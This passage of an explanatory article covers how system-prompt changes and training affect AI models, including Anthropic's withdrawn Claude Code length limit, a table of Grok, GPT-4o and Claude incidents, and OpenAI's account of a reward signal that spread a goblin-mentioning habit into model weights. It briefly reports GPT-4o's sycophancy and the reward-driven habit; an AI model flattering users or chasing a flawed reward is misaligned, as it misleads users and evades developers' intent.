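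Staff later removed prompt lines one by one and ran broader tests. One test showed a 3 percent drop for both Opus 4.7 and the older Opus 4.6, and Anthropic withdrew the length limit on 20 April. The company had been investigating complaints since early March, so the limit can explain only the last few days of complaints. InfoQ (2026) reports that a Reddit user still found the length instructions in the prompt after Anthropic's announcement.

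| Incident | Weak point | New checks the company announced |
|---|---|---|
| Grok, May 2025 | Someone bypassed the review | Public prompts, stricter review, round-the-clock monitoring |
| Grok, July 2025 | A code update restored old instructions | Removal of the old code, publication of the new prompt |
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | No release test for sycophancy | Tests for sycophancy, power to block a release over behaviour |
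| Claude Code, April 2026 | Tests too narrow to detect the drop | Broad tests on each model for every prompt edit, gradual release |

Stricter approval might have stopped the unauthorised Grok edit, but it would hardly have helped Anthropic, whose staff had tested the length limit for weeks. Few companies could repeat Anthropic's investigation, since detecting a 3 percent drop takes many test cases. A small company would probably learn of such a side effect from customers, if at all.

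### Can a prompt leave a lasting habit?

Editing a prompt doesn't change a model's weights, but developers may later train a model on replies that the prompt influenced. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) provides the clearest evidence that such training can spread a habit.

ChatGPT users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, whose system prompt included an instruction to use playful language. To encourage this style, OpenAI trained the model with a reward signal that turned out to favour replies mentioning goblins or gremlins. The Nerdy personality produced only 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's replies but two thirds of the goblin mentions.

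The habit also spread to replies without the Nerdy prompt, although OpenAI had applied the reward only when the prompt was present. During training, creature words increased by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. The company later found many creature words in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It describes a loop in which training rewards a habit, the model's replies show it more often, and some of those replies become examples for further training.

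OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality and removed the reward, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. Its staff therefore added an instruction to the coding agent Codex not to mention goblins. Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* reports that the instruction also bans mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. If a user deletes the instruction, the goblin references can return, because the habit is still in the model's weights.

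OpenAI also rewarded the replies, so the prompt alone didn't create this lasting habit. The company's account covers replies generated during training, not customers' conversations. No comparable public evidence shows that a rule in a shop's prompt has carried over into a later model through ordinary support chats.

If a developer trained a model on the headphone shop's chats without the prompt, the examples would show an agent refusing refunds after 30 days for no visible reason, and the model might learn to do the same for other shops. Keeping the prompt in the training data would help the model learn to follow the policy it reads. But OpenAI rewarded mentions of goblins only when the Nerdy prompt was present, and they also appeared without it, which suggests that keeping the prompt would reduce the risk but not remove it.
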